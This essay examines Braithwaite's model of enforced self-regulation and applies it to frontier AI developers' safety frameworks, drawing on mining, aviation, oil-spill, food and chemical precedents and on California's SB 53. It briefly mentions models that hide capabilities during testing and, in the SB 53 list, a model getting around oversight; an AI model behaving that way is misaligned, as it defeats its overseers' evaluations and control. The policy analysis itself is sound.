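# Enforced self-regulation: laws that make frontier AI developers publish and follow their own safety frameworks

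## How Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation works

Under enforced self-regulation, each company writes its own rules, a public agency approves them, and the state punishes the company for breaking them. The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite proposed it in *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982), a law review article on corporate crime that drew mostly on drug factories, coal mines and company accounts. Since 2025, California, New York and the European Union have put in place AI rules that work partly the same way. These rules apply to frontier AI developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train AI models at or near the most capable level of the day. The developers' safety frameworks are the rules they write for themselves.

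### What a safety framework contains

A safety framework is a document in which a developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it worries about, how it tests for them, and what it will do if a model has them. Anthropic calls its document a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework, but their structure is much the same. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) credits Holden Karnofsky with the general formula, the "if-then commitment", which says that if a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place.

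*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, sets passages from twelve companies' frameworks side by side. In OpenAI's entry on biology, for example, a model reaches the "High" capability threshold if it gives a novice (someone with only basic training in the field) enough help to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI measures that help against what the same person could do with the tools of 2021. When testing a model, OpenAI tries to draw out everything it can do, because a model that has the ability but doesn't show it in testing would be wrongly judged to be below the threshold. If the model crosses the threshold, OpenAI must add safeguards, and it must not release the model until they "sufficiently minimize" the risk. At a higher threshold, "Critical", OpenAI requires safeguards even during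 development, whether or not it plans a release.

A complete framework sets capability thresholds, tests models against them, and specifies the safeguards and decisions that follow, though many frameworks lack at least one of these parts. Of the twelve frameworks METR counted, all described safeguards for released models, nine set capability thresholds, eight gave conditions for halting development, and only seven committed the company to drawing out a model's full capabilities during tests.

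Developers began publishing safety frameworks voluntarily in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one. According to the UK Government's announcement, they also pledged, in the most extreme cases, not to develop or deploy a model at all if safeguards could not keep its risks below the thresholds. Four more companies signed later, but there was no penalty for breaking these promises. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in its November update, cites a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly, doing best on measures such as watermarking and worst on securing model weights, the files that hold a trained model.

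### Why a self-written benchmark is circular

The new laws can make it illegal for a company to break its own safety framework. California's SB 53, for instance, obliges a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish one. This improves on a voluntary promise because breaking the framework can now carry a penalty. But the developer still writes the framework, which creates a problem of circularity because the developer is judged against its own benchmark.

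Two companies could have equally dangerous models but different frameworks. One has promised to hold back any model that would help a novice make a pathogen, and the other only a model that would help an expert invent a new one. If both release models that meet only the first threshold, only the first company has violated its framework, so the law punishes the company that promised more. This gives companies a reason to promise less when they next revise their frameworks.

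The frameworks do differ in roughly this way. OpenAI compares a model's help with biological weapons to that of the tools available in 2021, Google DeepMind compares it to a world without generative AI, and Microsoft grades it in four levels by the skill of the person receiving it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds similar variation in how often developers test, how much margin they leave below a threshold, and whether their last resort is to pause development or delete the model. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that because outsiders often cannot compare or audit the thresholds, a company can defend the release speed it prefers while claiming safety commitments much like its competitors'.

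The developer can also change the standard it is held to. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since September 2023, five of them from 2026. Frequent revision is reasonable in a fast-moving field, and a developer may revise because it has learned something, so the direction of the changes matters more than their number. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced commitments through successive versions of several developers' frameworks and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. That share may be a little high, because a language model did the first round of coding and the coding rules count a commitment as weakened if a revision both strengthened and weakened it. Even after a generous allowance for this, these developers have loosened their own rules more often than they have tightened them.

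Braithwaite wrote about pharmaceuticals and coal, but he faced the same difficulty. Most of his model is meant to avoid it while still getting the benefits of letting companies write their own rules.

### The model step by step

Braithwaite's starting point was that detailed government regulation was slow and expensive and tended to freeze an industry's methods at whatever was standard when officials wrote the rule, while trusting companies to regulate themselves was, in his word, naive. He and his colleagues had interviewed more than 200 senior executives at fifty transnational companies, and he was struck by how much better companies were at finding their own violations than governments were. At one Australian subsidiary of an American drug maker, headquarters sent three inspectors twice a year, unannounced, for over a week each time. The health department sent one inspector for one day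 a year, and the staff knew when. Company inspectors could also use methods that government inspectors could not. One quality manager slipped weak samples of a drug into his own laboratory's routine to see whether the staff would report them or just write down 100% strength.

Braithwaite thought that a company able to regulate itself would not always be willing to. A voluntary programme would stop violations that cost the company money and those that neither cost nor made it money. It would also stop a few profitable ones, where management wanted to show employees that the rules were serious. For other profitable violations, management would mostly ignore its own inspectors. His model therefore keeps the company's inspectors but backs them with the threat of state enforcement.

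Enforced self-regulation begins with the government legally requiring every company to write rules fitted to its own business and hazards. A company might try to escape liability by writing none, so Braithwaite suggested punishing companies more severely for having no rules than for breaking them.

The company then submits its rules to a regulatory agency, which either approves them or sends them back for revision if they are too weak. Braithwaite calls this step ratification. Citizens' groups and other interested parties comment on the draft before the agency decides.

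The agency may approve only rules that meet minimum standards set by law. Summaries of the idea often leave out this requirement, but without it officials would have only their own opinion to judge a company's rules by. Braithwaite suggested several ways a legislature could write such standards without prescribing every detail or resorting to platitudes. For coal mining, Congress might forbid the agency to approve any company's rules unless they offered better safety than the existing statute did. It might order the agency to run the approval process so as to halve deaths and injuries by a certain year. Or it might base the standard on the best performers. Five of the twenty largest American coal producers had kept their rates below six injuries that made a miner miss work per 200,000 hours worked, and the agency could demand rules strict enough to bring other companies to that level. For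 pollution, the law could define a degree of ecological threat that no company's rules may allow. Each of these standards would give an official grounds to refuse a company's rules without telling the company how to run its mine or factory.

A minimum standard in this sense is a floor, and Braithwaite did not want the agency to require every firm to exceed it by the same amount. He borrowed the reason from the economists Viscusi and Zeckhauser. When a regulator tightens a standard, the firms that comply perform better, but compliance costs rise steeply while the expected penalty for violations stays about the same, so more firms choose not to comply. At some point a stricter rule makes overall performance worse. That point differs between firms (for example, fixing an old plant is more expensive than designing a new one well), so an agency that approves rules firm by firm can demand more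 from those that can comply cheaply.

Once the agency has approved the rules, the company enforces them. It sets up and pays for an internal compliance group, independent of the managers whose work it inspects, to look for violations and recommend discipline for the people responsible. Management can overrule the group, but the director of compliance must then report this to the agency, and failing to do so is a crime. Braithwaite would also have directors sign a declaration every quarter that the company had either fixed or reported every violation the group found.

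The inspection group's routine reports stay confidential only as long as the company follows the group's advice. Braithwaite believed that if inspectors expected officials to read every page, they would write for the officials and the reports would turn into public relations.

The state mainly oversees the company's compliance group. Government auditors check that the group is independent and tough, partly by counting how many violators the company has disciplined and how severely. They also make occasional spot checks on the factory floor to test independently whether the group is missing violations. Breaking an approved rule is an offence that the state prosecutes, and it enforces most heavily against companies that subvert their compliance groups.

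Braithwaite used company accounts to illustrate the whole scheme. Most countries required accounts to be "true and fair", but accountants disagreed about what that meant, so a prosecuted company could always find an eminent one to defend its books. A detailed government code would not have been much better, because the rules that suit a bank do not suit a tiny business. Under his model, each company would write its own accounting rules, the agency would approve them, and investors could read them. Any departure from those rules would by definition be an unacceptable practice and an offence.

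Braithwaite reduced the model to two elements. First, the company writes its own rules and the state prosecutes violations of them. Second, the state requires the company to enforce those rules internally and monitors whether it does. He found each element in existing law, for example in the rules on airline routes, mine roofs and oil spills, but he found no full scheme that combined them.

Under voluntary self-regulation, a company writes its own rules, checks its own compliance and decides whether to punish its own breaches. Under detailed government regulation, the state writes one set of rules for all companies and uses its own inspectors to check compliance. Under Braithwaite's model, the company writes the rules and does the daily checking, but the state can reject the rules, audit the company's checkers and punish breaches. If the state could not reject the rules, the company would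 again be held only to standards it had chosen for itself.

### The strengths that matter most for AI

Braithwaite claimed eleven strengths for the model. Some are about saving public money or disciplining individual employees and have little to do with AI developers, but four apply well to them.

A company's own rules need only cover its own circumstances, so they can be both shorter and more exact than government rules. Government has to write for a whole economy, and it ends up with either enormous codes or bland ones aimed at the lowest common denominator. The argument suits frontier AI, where a handful of companies build different systems and sell them in different ways.

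The rules can also change quickly. When scientists discover a new industrial carcinogen, a general regulation may take years because every affected industry objects to something in the draft. Braithwaite would have the government order all companies to write stricter rules at once. The willing majority would start following theirs while the agency argued with the rest, and even an inadequate new rule from a reluctant company might improve on its old one. The agency could also make a concession to one company without worrying that it set a precedent for the others. This appeals to people who write AI policy, since a statute that named particular tests would be out of date within months. In Braithwaite's scheme, though, the agency can still reject a revised rule. A developer that revises its framework by posting a new version on its website can move even faster, but the circularity is then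 at its worst, because the developer alone decides which rules it has to follow.

Braithwaite also argued that companies are more committed to rules they write themselves. A senior executive at an international drug company had told him that if the firm fudged a research result, it was the Health Department's job to find out. People who have written a rule find it harder to treat it as somebody else's problem, or to excuse a breach by calling the law an ass, and research on organisations suggested that people carry out decisions better when they have helped make them. Braithwaite admitted that the effect fades when the agency vetoes a company's draft and insists on something the company dislikes. This drawback arises at the approval step, which is also the step that solves circularity, and the more the agency changes the rules there, the less they feel like the company's own.

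Finally, prosecutors should find convictions easier. Exact rules leave less room to argue about wording, and simple ones leave fewer loopholes. If management has defied its compliance group, the prosecutor also starts with a written report and a list of insiders to subpoena. All of this assumes that the rules are exact. A company that expects to be prosecuted under its own words has an incentive to choose vague ones, and the frameworks in METR's comparison contain a fair number. OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize", for example, is vague in much the same way as "true and fair". Microsoft's framework defends qualitative thresholds on the ground that they offer flexibility while the science is immature, which is scientifically reasonable but would also help the company as a defendant. In Braithwaite's scheme the agency can send a vague rule back, but where no agency approves the text, the developer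 controls how easy it will be to convict.

### The weaknesses, and how far his replies reach

He also listed nine weaknesses, with a reply to each, and was unusually frank about which replies he thought were good.

One objection is that the agency must read and approve thousands of sets of rules if every company has its own. Braithwaite answered that approving rules for one firm is far simpler than writing rules for all, and that many firms would copy large blocks from each other or from a trade association's model. American mine safety officials told him that the work was slow at first but that most plans by then took them a couple of days, with up to thirty for an unusual one. Despite this evidence, he called his conclusion a guess. For AI, the number of frameworks is no obstacle, since only twelve companies had published one by December 2025, but judging them would be hard. Braithwaite's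 answer relied on junior civil servants handling routine cases by following guidelines, and there is no routine yet for deciding whether a company has put its bioweapons threshold in the right place.

A second worry was co-optation, the capture of the regulator by the firms it regulates. National campaigners will organise against a weak national pollution standard but are unlikely to turn up for one factory's permit, so company-by-company approval may lead to cosy private deals. Braithwaite replied that local people sometimes care more than national ones do, and he knew of miners whose protests had made officials withdraw their approval of a roof plan. Where local pressure would not be enough, as with the limit on coal dust in the air, he wanted a non-negotiable national limit, and any mine that could not meet it should close. His answer depends almost entirely on these minimum standards,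 because without them the only safeguard is that local people might complain, and a frontier AI model has no local community like a mine's.

Braithwaite conceded that there was no satisfactory answer to the objection that companies will write rules to evade the spirit of the law. Company lawyers would go over the draft more carefully than any government employee, and they would sneak things past. But businesses exploit loopholes in every system, and studying corporate crime had taught him that complexity is what makes convictions so hard to get. He therefore suspected that simple rules written under a company's influence would be no easier to evade than complicated rules written by the state, though he added that only evidence could settle the question. Government approval also helps a little here, because even an overworked official who misses subtle loopholes may catch obvious ones.

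Braithwaite's readers pressed him hardest on the compliance group, whose independence nobody can fully guarantee because its members may put loyalty to the company first or management may pressure them. He wanted the compliance director to report to the chief executive or a board committee, and compliance staff to control each other's hiring, bonuses and budgets. He thought the best protection came from outside the company, through a law making it a crime to fail to report. He granted that a determined management could still make compliance staff miserable by refusing travel requests, assigning bad offices and reshuffling people. But he answered cynics that he had seen tough compliance groups in drug companies prevail over executives who wanted to put profit ahead of safety.

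This part of Braithwaite's argument depends on the reporting duty, not on approval or minimum standards. It also assumes that the company can afford to lose a batch. Braithwaite argued that a company president would seldom overrule the quality inspectors, because nobody sane would risk injuring customers for one batch of pills. A lost batch is a serious problem for the marketing manager but a minor one for the president. Holding back a frontier model costs more, since it may be the company's main product for the year and competitors will not wait. Jonas Schuett, whose case for internal audit at AI developers *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* summarises, similarly argues that pausing is so expensive that developers have a strong incentive to comply superficially. In such a company, the pressure to overrule inspectors comes from the president, to whom Braithwaite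 wanted them to report.

Braithwaite's answers to two of the remaining objections, like his answer on co-optation, depend on government approval of companies' rules. Critics might say that letting companies write law replaces common standards with a kind of moral relativism. He answered that this depends on how firmly agencies insist on putting the important absolute standards into every company's rules. Critics might also say that it hands lawmaking to private power. He quickly dismissed this because companies already make and enforce rules for their employees, and his model would at least subject those rules to an elected government's veto, but this answer fails without the veto. His answer to the complaint that managers cannot simply command obedience in a large organisation holds even without approval, because a safety officer can point to the force of law behind a rule whoever wrote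 it. The other two objections concerned companies' paperwork and whether Western courts would accept privately written rules as law, and he thought existing practice largely answered both.

Braithwaite left some questions open, including how to define criminal intent so that companies could not write that standard themselves too. He also did not think the model could work alone. Small firms could not support an independent compliance group and would still need government inspectors, and in areas where little was at stake, voluntary self-regulation was cheaper and good enough.

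### What changed in 1992

Ten years later he published a revised version as a chapter of *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992), a book written with the legal scholar Ian Ayres. The chapter kept the steps of the model and most of the text, but the book placed the model in a larger theory that arranges regulatory strategies in a pyramid. Voluntary self-regulation is at the base, where most industries should be most of the time. Enforced self-regulation is the next level up, followed by ordinary government rules with punishment at the regulator's discretion and, at the top, government rules with automatic punishment. The state starts low and makes clear that it will move up if companies abuse its trust, which gives them a reason to make the milder arrangement work. A government that cannot credibly escalate gets less cooperation at the base.

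The original 1982 proposal relied on approval and prosecution to put pressure on companies. By 1992, an industry that wrote weak rules also risked being moved to the next level of the pyramid and losing the right to write its own.

Ayres and Braithwaite also gave outsiders a larger role. Public interest groups would still comment on the draft rules, but where feasible they would now also join the inspection group (a union could join the workplace safety team, for example) and would learn when management defied its inspectors. They were worried about regulatory capture and wanted a participant from outside both the company and the state.

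They added a weakness that the article had missed. Government inspectors are sometimes more efficient than a company's own, either because the firms are too small to hire experts or because government inspectors who visit many firms can pass on good ideas from the best ones. They accepted that this was true of nursing homes. Elsewhere they thought that insiders' knowledge would usually outweigh this advantage, and that regulators would in any case still lack the money to do the job themselves.

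The default rule is the addition that bears most directly on circularity. The state can let firms choose whether to write their own rules and publish a default set for those that don't. The defaults might be terms that most firms would have agreed to anyway, which saves small companies the trouble of drafting. Or the state can make them deliberately strict, so that a company that wants something else has the burden of proposing and justifying it. The defaults also give the agency its own text to compare with a company's draft, and they still apply to a company whose draft the agency refuses.

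## Earlier laws that enforced rules written by the regulated firm

### Rules that a government approved first

American coal mines already had something close to a default rule when Braithwaite wrote. Roof falls were the leading cause of fatal mine accidents. Federal regulations let each operator write its own plan for supporting the roof, subject to approval by the Mine Safety and Health Administration. The regulations set standards for seven types of roof support, such as bolting. An operator could also invent its own method if it convinced the agency's district manager that miners would be at least as well protected, so the published standards served as both a default and a minimum.

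From December 1979, federal prosecutors also won criminal convictions in several cases based partly on departures from approved roof plans. In one, a roof fall at the Vanhoose Coal Company killed one miner and injured another, and a mine official went to prison for sixty days for failing to follow the plan. Braithwaite knew of no other executive jailed for breaking rules that a company had written and a government had approved. The sentence was short for a case involving a death, but it showed that courts would treat a company's own rules as law.

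Approving company-written rules took the agency little time. An ordinary plan took a couple of days. Mining companies could also petition to replace a general safety standard with one of their own that protected miners equally well, and the agency had granted about 600 such petitions since 1977, each taking roughly three person-days. For dust control, about 90% of the submissions were questionnaires that the agency supplied and the company filled in. This saved the agency work, but those companies were barely writing their own rules. An AI regulator could probably cut its workload in the same way by publishing a template for safety frameworks, but it would lose some of the fit between rules and company that justified the model.

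Officials told Braithwaite that they rarely had to cite a company for breaking a standard it had petitioned for, because companies were committed to rules they had sought themselves. That may be right, but citations could also have been rare because officials made few checks.

Airlines in every country worked under a similar arrangement. Before flying a new route, an airline wrote operating procedures covering matters such as the flight path, approach altitudes and survival equipment. The national aviation authority approved the procedures and punished violations, in Australia with fines, loss of licence or prison. Braithwaite expected officials to approve standard rules for New York to London with little scrutiny and to examine an unusual route very carefully. They did not carefully examine the procedures for an Air New Zealand flight to Antarctica that crashed with 257 people aboard, and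 he partly blamed the crash on this. A new safety framework for a frontier model is more like the Antarctic route than the London one, because officials have few earlier cases to compare it with.

The Chrysler case showed that a company could be penalized for breaking its own rule even if it did no obvious harm. To sell a car in the United States, a manufacturer needed a certificate of conformity with emission controls, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued after approving an application that listed the vehicle features likely to affect emissions. Chrysler built cars that departed from some of its listed specifications. It argued that the cars still met the federal emission limits, but a federal appeals court upheld the penalties in 1979. Braithwaite took the case to mean that a company's particular standards bind it even when it could meet the general standard behind them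 without complying fully.

An AI developer accused of skipping a safeguard in its framework will probably reply that the model was safe without it. Under the reasoning in Chrysler, that would be no defence. However, the government had approved Chrysler's specifications and made them a condition of sale, so a court might be less strict about a framework that no official had approved.

### Oil-spill plans, which nobody approved

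The oil-spill rules under the Clean Water Act are the closest precedent for a law that enforces rules the regulator has not approved. Companies that produced, stored or distributed oil had to write a plan for preventing and containing spills. A professional engineer certified that the plan followed good engineering practice, and the EPA normally reviewed it only if oil was spilled. Yet a company that departed from its plan faced civil penalties of $5,000 a day. Braithwaite remarked that by enforcing plans it had not approved, the agency had gone further than he was proposing.

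California's SB 53 also makes a developer's own text binding without an approval step. The oil rules partly made up for the lack of approval by requiring companies to follow agency guidelines when they wrote their plans, and by relying on certification by engineers, whose profession had an established idea of good practice. AI safety has no comparable licensed profession, and experts still disagree about where to set capability thresholds, so a certificate of good practice would mean much less.

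Reviewing a plan after the accident also suits oil better than AI. Most spills are small enough that the agency can read the plan afterwards, correct it and prevent the next one. After the kind of catastrophe that frontier AI laws exist to prevent, the review would come too late, though it could still work if smaller incidents triggered it. Braithwaite gave no figures on how many spills the plans prevented, so we know from the oil rules that such a law can exist, but not how well it works.

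### Internal inspectors at drug laboratories

All these schemes enforced privately written rules. In the other half of Braithwaite's model, the state makes companies police themselves. His best example was the Good Laboratory Practice rules, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) introduced in 1978 after allegations that drug companies had replaced animals that fell ill during experiments. The rules required every drug-testing laboratory to have a quality assurance unit that checked the work and reported to management. It was an offence for management not to know about violations the unit had found.

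Companies objected to letting officials and consumer groups read the unit's reports, for the same reason that Braithwaite wanted routine reports kept confidential. The FDA accepted the objection, and its inspectors checked that the unit worked properly but did not routinely ask for its findings. Braithwaite proposed a different compromise, in which a company loses this confidentiality when it defies its own inspectors. However, the units enforced the government's rules, not rules the companies had written.

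### When requiring a plan makes sense

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) treats enforced self-regulation as one form of management-based regulation, in which the law requires firms to plan and write internal rules that serve a public goal. Other forms do not require approval of the plan, or even require the firm to follow it. Governments have used management-based regulation in settings as different as American food plants and British railways.

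They compared requiring plans with two more familiar tools. A technology standard specifies the equipment or method firms must use, and it works when firms are alike and their methods change slowly. A performance standard specifies the result firms must achieve, and it works when the government can measure results cheaply. Requiring plans makes most sense when neither condition holds, as with chemical accidents, which are rare and have different causes in each plant.

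Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, apply the argument to AI and hold that fixed regulatory barriers are unrealistic. The Society for Risk Analysis' summary of their article, *The Future of AI Regulation* (2025), gives the reason that AI is too varied. That reason is weaker for a handful of frontier developers than for AI as a whole. Two stronger reasons are that AI changes quickly and that results are hard to measure, because nobody can judge a safety measure by waiting to see how many catastrophes occur.

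Coglianese and Lazer modelled whether a firm will plan honestly as a decision in two stages. The firm first decides whether to plan, which costs it C. It learns M, its profit or loss from carrying out the plan, only by planning. With no regulation, the firm plans if its expected payoff, E(M), is greater than C, and it carries out the plan if M is positive. The state can add an expected penalty P1 for failing to plan and another, P2, for failing to follow through. If M is negative, the firm will follow the plan only when P2 is larger than the loss.

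These numbers determine what the state needs to enforce. If planning looks like a waste of money but would reveal savings, the state only has to make firms plan. If planning reveals something good for the public but costly for the firm, the state has to enforce the plan as well. But a firm that expects this may choose to learn less. In one of their examples, a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will uncover a saving of $1 million, so planning is worth up to $100,000 to it. If there is also a 10% chance that planning will uncover a problem that the regulator will force the firm to fix for $2 million, the expected value falls to minus $100,000, before counting the cost of planning. A firm that is free to choose will then not plan.

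Much of an AI developer's planning consists of testing a model for dangerous capabilities, and the tests may show that it needs stronger safeguards or a delay, either of which is expensive. A law that only makes developers follow whatever they have written therefore gives them a reason to test less and promise less. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that the state usually has to enforce both the planning and the implementation. They expect firms to write plans that minimise their own costs if the regulator cannot judge the planning. This is the circularity problem again, and it arises even if every firm follows its plan fully.

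### What happened in food plants

American meat and poultry plants operate under this kind of law, with inspectors who are present but cannot judge the plans. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture required each plant to list the hazards at every stage of processing, identify the points where it could control them, set and monitor a limit at each point, and correct any failure. Regulators call this system Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). A plant did not need advance approval, but the department could later find its plan inadequate.

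The department had inspectors at every plant. When it reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44, and 42 had not completed their hazard analysis. The 47 were under 1% of all plants, so the industry as a whole may have done better or worse. Coglianese and Lazer's explanation, taken from a report by Congress's auditors, is that inspectors who had spent their careers looking at and smelling carcasses could check whether a plant followed its plan but lacked the expertise to judge the plan itself. Officials in the two largest inspection offices said they might need up to five more years to review all the plans in their areas.

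The FDA visited fish processors only once a year. Inspectors usually looked at one product line, and on about half of the visits it was idle, so they could check only paperwork. Three years after the rules took effect, most processors still had plans that did not comply. Canada required fish processors to get their plans approved in advance. Coglianese and Lazer attribute the difference to money, since the Canadian regulator could afford to read the plans and the FDA could not.

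Even so, food seems to have become safer. Salmonella in meat and poultry fell by between 10% and 60%, depending on the product, after the plans were introduced, and infections from seven major foodborne bacteria dropped by 23% between 1996 and 2001. Coglianese and Lazer warn that these before-and-after comparisons do not control for other causes. The department also tested meat against its own limits for Salmonella and E. coli, and the data cannot separate the effect of this testing from that of the plans. In 2001 a federal appeals court held that the Salmonella limits went beyond the department's powers, partly because they counted contamination already on the meat when it reached the plant. A regulator that wants to add a minimum standard to company plans needs clear statutory authority.

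The evidence on chemical plants is weaker. Damage claims in the industry fell by 40% between 1987 and 1997, but the workplace safety agency did not adopt its rule requiring hazard analysis and written procedures until 1992.

### What happened to toxic chemicals

Massachusetts tried a much weaker version. Its law required firms that used large quantities of toxic chemicals to study where the chemicals went and write a plan for using less. A planner authorised by the state certified each plan, but the plans stayed confidential, and firms did not have to carry them out. In one survey, about 80% of facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified. The state reported that toxic chemical use fell by 41% and releases by 87% between 1990 and 1999, and it gave the law part of the credit. But many New England states without such a law also beat the national average,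 so the law probably had less effect than these figures suggest.

*Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) isolated the effect better by comparing plants across states. Fourteen states adopted planning laws of this kind in the 1990s and the others did not. Data on just over 31,000 plants showed that those under a planning law cut their toxic releases by more than plants elsewhere. Among the studies here, this is the strongest evidence that a mandatory plan can change what firms do, because the comparison removes national trends. The result is somewhat less certain because the states that chose to pass such laws may have differed in other ways too.

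*The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* uses differences in the timing and design of federal and state pollution-prevention programmes to estimate their effects, and finds that the state programmes cut releases by 11% to 15%. Penalties added to the effect only for chemicals that regulators could easily monitor. An earlier version, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, notes that plants report their own releases, so closer monitoring can raise or lower the reported numbers, depending on whether regulators can verify them. A plant that starts reporting honestly may look as though it has become dirtier. AI incident reports will have the same problem, so a regulator should not assume that the developer with the fewest reports is the safest.

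Toxic chemicals are also a favourable case, because a firm that wastes less of a chemical buys less of it. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, M is often positive, so the law only has to make the firm look for these savings. Some AI safeguards also benefit the developer, such as securing its model's files against theft, but delaying a release does not.

Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, reviewed four empirical studies of such programmes, some run by governments and some by industry. They concluded that the programmes can produce real gains, but that the gains are unlikely to be large or reliable enough to make planning the main method of environmental protection. They also describe research by Robert Kagan and colleagues on pulp and paper mills in four countries. Some managers, the "true believers", went well beyond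 what the law required, while the "environmental laggards" resisted even basic legal duties. Planning laws add little for managers who already exceed the law, and they need enforcement to change the behaviour of those who resist it.

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) found that organisations with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to keep their promises to police themselves, which suggests that self-regulation is a bad way to reform the firms that most need reforming. They concluded that self-regulation can draw on an organisation's wish to behave well but cannot replace traditional enforcement. *A Reflection on the Current Local Authority Led Regulation Model*, on British workplace safety inspection, cites research by Wilson and colleagues that found small and medium-sized firms could not regulate themselves on environmental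 matters and relied on the regulator to point out their breaches. It also cites evidence that accident rates improve when focused regulations oblige even small firms to have formal systems, so vague duties may be more of a problem than size alone.

### Which conditions hold for AI developers

Frontier AI developers have money and expert staff, and they already write frameworks, so the trouble that small firms have with self-regulation hardly applies to them. But their expertise also makes them hard to supervise. Coglianese and Lazer noticed that a food company gains little by listing a hazard that inspectors would never spot themselves, especially if it is expensive to fix, yet these are the hazards that the company's special knowledge should reveal. Similarly, the staff who train a frontier model will often be the only people in a position to notice that it behaves oddly, and an official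 reading the framework may not know what is missing. Developers' uneven record on their earlier voluntary commitments is a further reason not to rely on good will, given what Short and Toffel found about poor compliers.

Regulators of frontier AI have few measurable results to check. A laboratory can count Salmonella in a sample without relying on the meat plant's word. Capability tests are the nearest substitute in AI, but developers usually run them, and outside testers need the developer to give them access to the model. Regulators can more easily check whether a developer did what it promised, such as running a test before release and publishing the result. These checks are useful, but a developer could pass all of them with a weak framework, much as a meat plant could follow an incomplete hazard analysis.

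Coglianese and Lazer argue that reviewing plans before firms use them helps when it is hard to say in advance what a good plan looks like, when firms have a reason to hide what they learn, and when the regulator has advice to offer. It becomes impractical when there are too many plans for the agency's budget. The first two conditions favour early review of safety frameworks, because a threshold for help with bioweapons is hard to specify in advance and developers have a reason to play down results that would delay a release. There are so few frameworks to read that budget is a smaller obstacle than expertise. An agency that hires people who can check compliance but can't judge thresholds would probably repeat the meat inspectors' experience.

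## California's SB 53

### From a vetoed bill to "trust but verify"

California first attempted a stricter law, SB 1047, in 2024. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), the bill would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them for safety, undergo an outside audit every year, and be able to shut a model down promptly. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have given courts a standard that the developers had not written themselves. Both chambers passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting among other things that it covered models based on their size and cost rather than how dangerous their uses were.

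Newsom then turned to a group of academics, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. In June 2025 they published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which summed up their approach as "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study led by Scott Singer at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning. Developers have much of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check their claims. Lawmakers may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. A disclosure law is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later rules.

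This is a good reason not to write a bioweapons threshold into a statute, but a weaker reason for having no agency read the frameworks before they take effect, because an agency that had to judge them would learn a lot about AI risk.

The legislative history is in LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in January 2025, and the Senate passed an early version by 37 votes to 0 in May, before the working group reported. The Assembly amended it several times, most recently on 5 September, and passed it by 59 to 7 a week later. The Senate accepted the changes by 29 to 8, and Newsom signed the bill on 29 September. It took effect on 1 January 2026 as the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of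 the new law. At the time, few of the many state AI bills dealt with catastrophic risk, and SB 53 was the first of those to pass (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

The late amendments, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed, narrowed the bill. "Safety and security protocols" became "frontier AI frameworks", which only the larger developers had to have. The bill no longer covered models trained with less than a set amount of computation. The Attorney General could no longer adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. New exemptions included one for information from a model that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that the bill had lost safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the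 technology industry.

### Ten topics and no thresholds

The duty to have a framework is in section 22757.12 of the state's Business and Professions Code, which Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* reproduces. A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for its frontier models. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten matters:

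1. Incorporating national standards, international standards and the industry's agreed best practices.
2. Defining and assessing the capability thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk.
3. Applying safeguards on the basis of those assessments.
4. Reviewing the assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company.
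5. Using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards.
6. Revisiting and updating the framework, including how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new public report.
7. Securing unreleased model weights against outsiders and its own staff.
8. Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents.
9. Setting up internal governance to make sure that all this happens.
10. Assessing and managing catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

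Every item requires the developer to address a topic but lets it decide the content. The second requires it to have thresholds, or at least to describe its approach to them, but lets it choose where to set them. The third requires it to describe how it applies safeguards but sets no minimum for how well they must work. A developer could satisfy both by writing that it would worry only about a model that could design a new pathogen without help, that it would test for this once before each release, and that a positive result would lead to a briefing for its board.

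The word "approaches" matters most in the fifth item, which a developer can satisfy by writing that it brings in outside testers when it thinks they would be useful. The first item could in principle bring an outside standard into a framework, but the developer chooses which standards to adopt and how far. No item requires a developer to say when it would stop developing a model. METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve frameworks it compared, and SB 53 does not require the companies behind the other four to add any.

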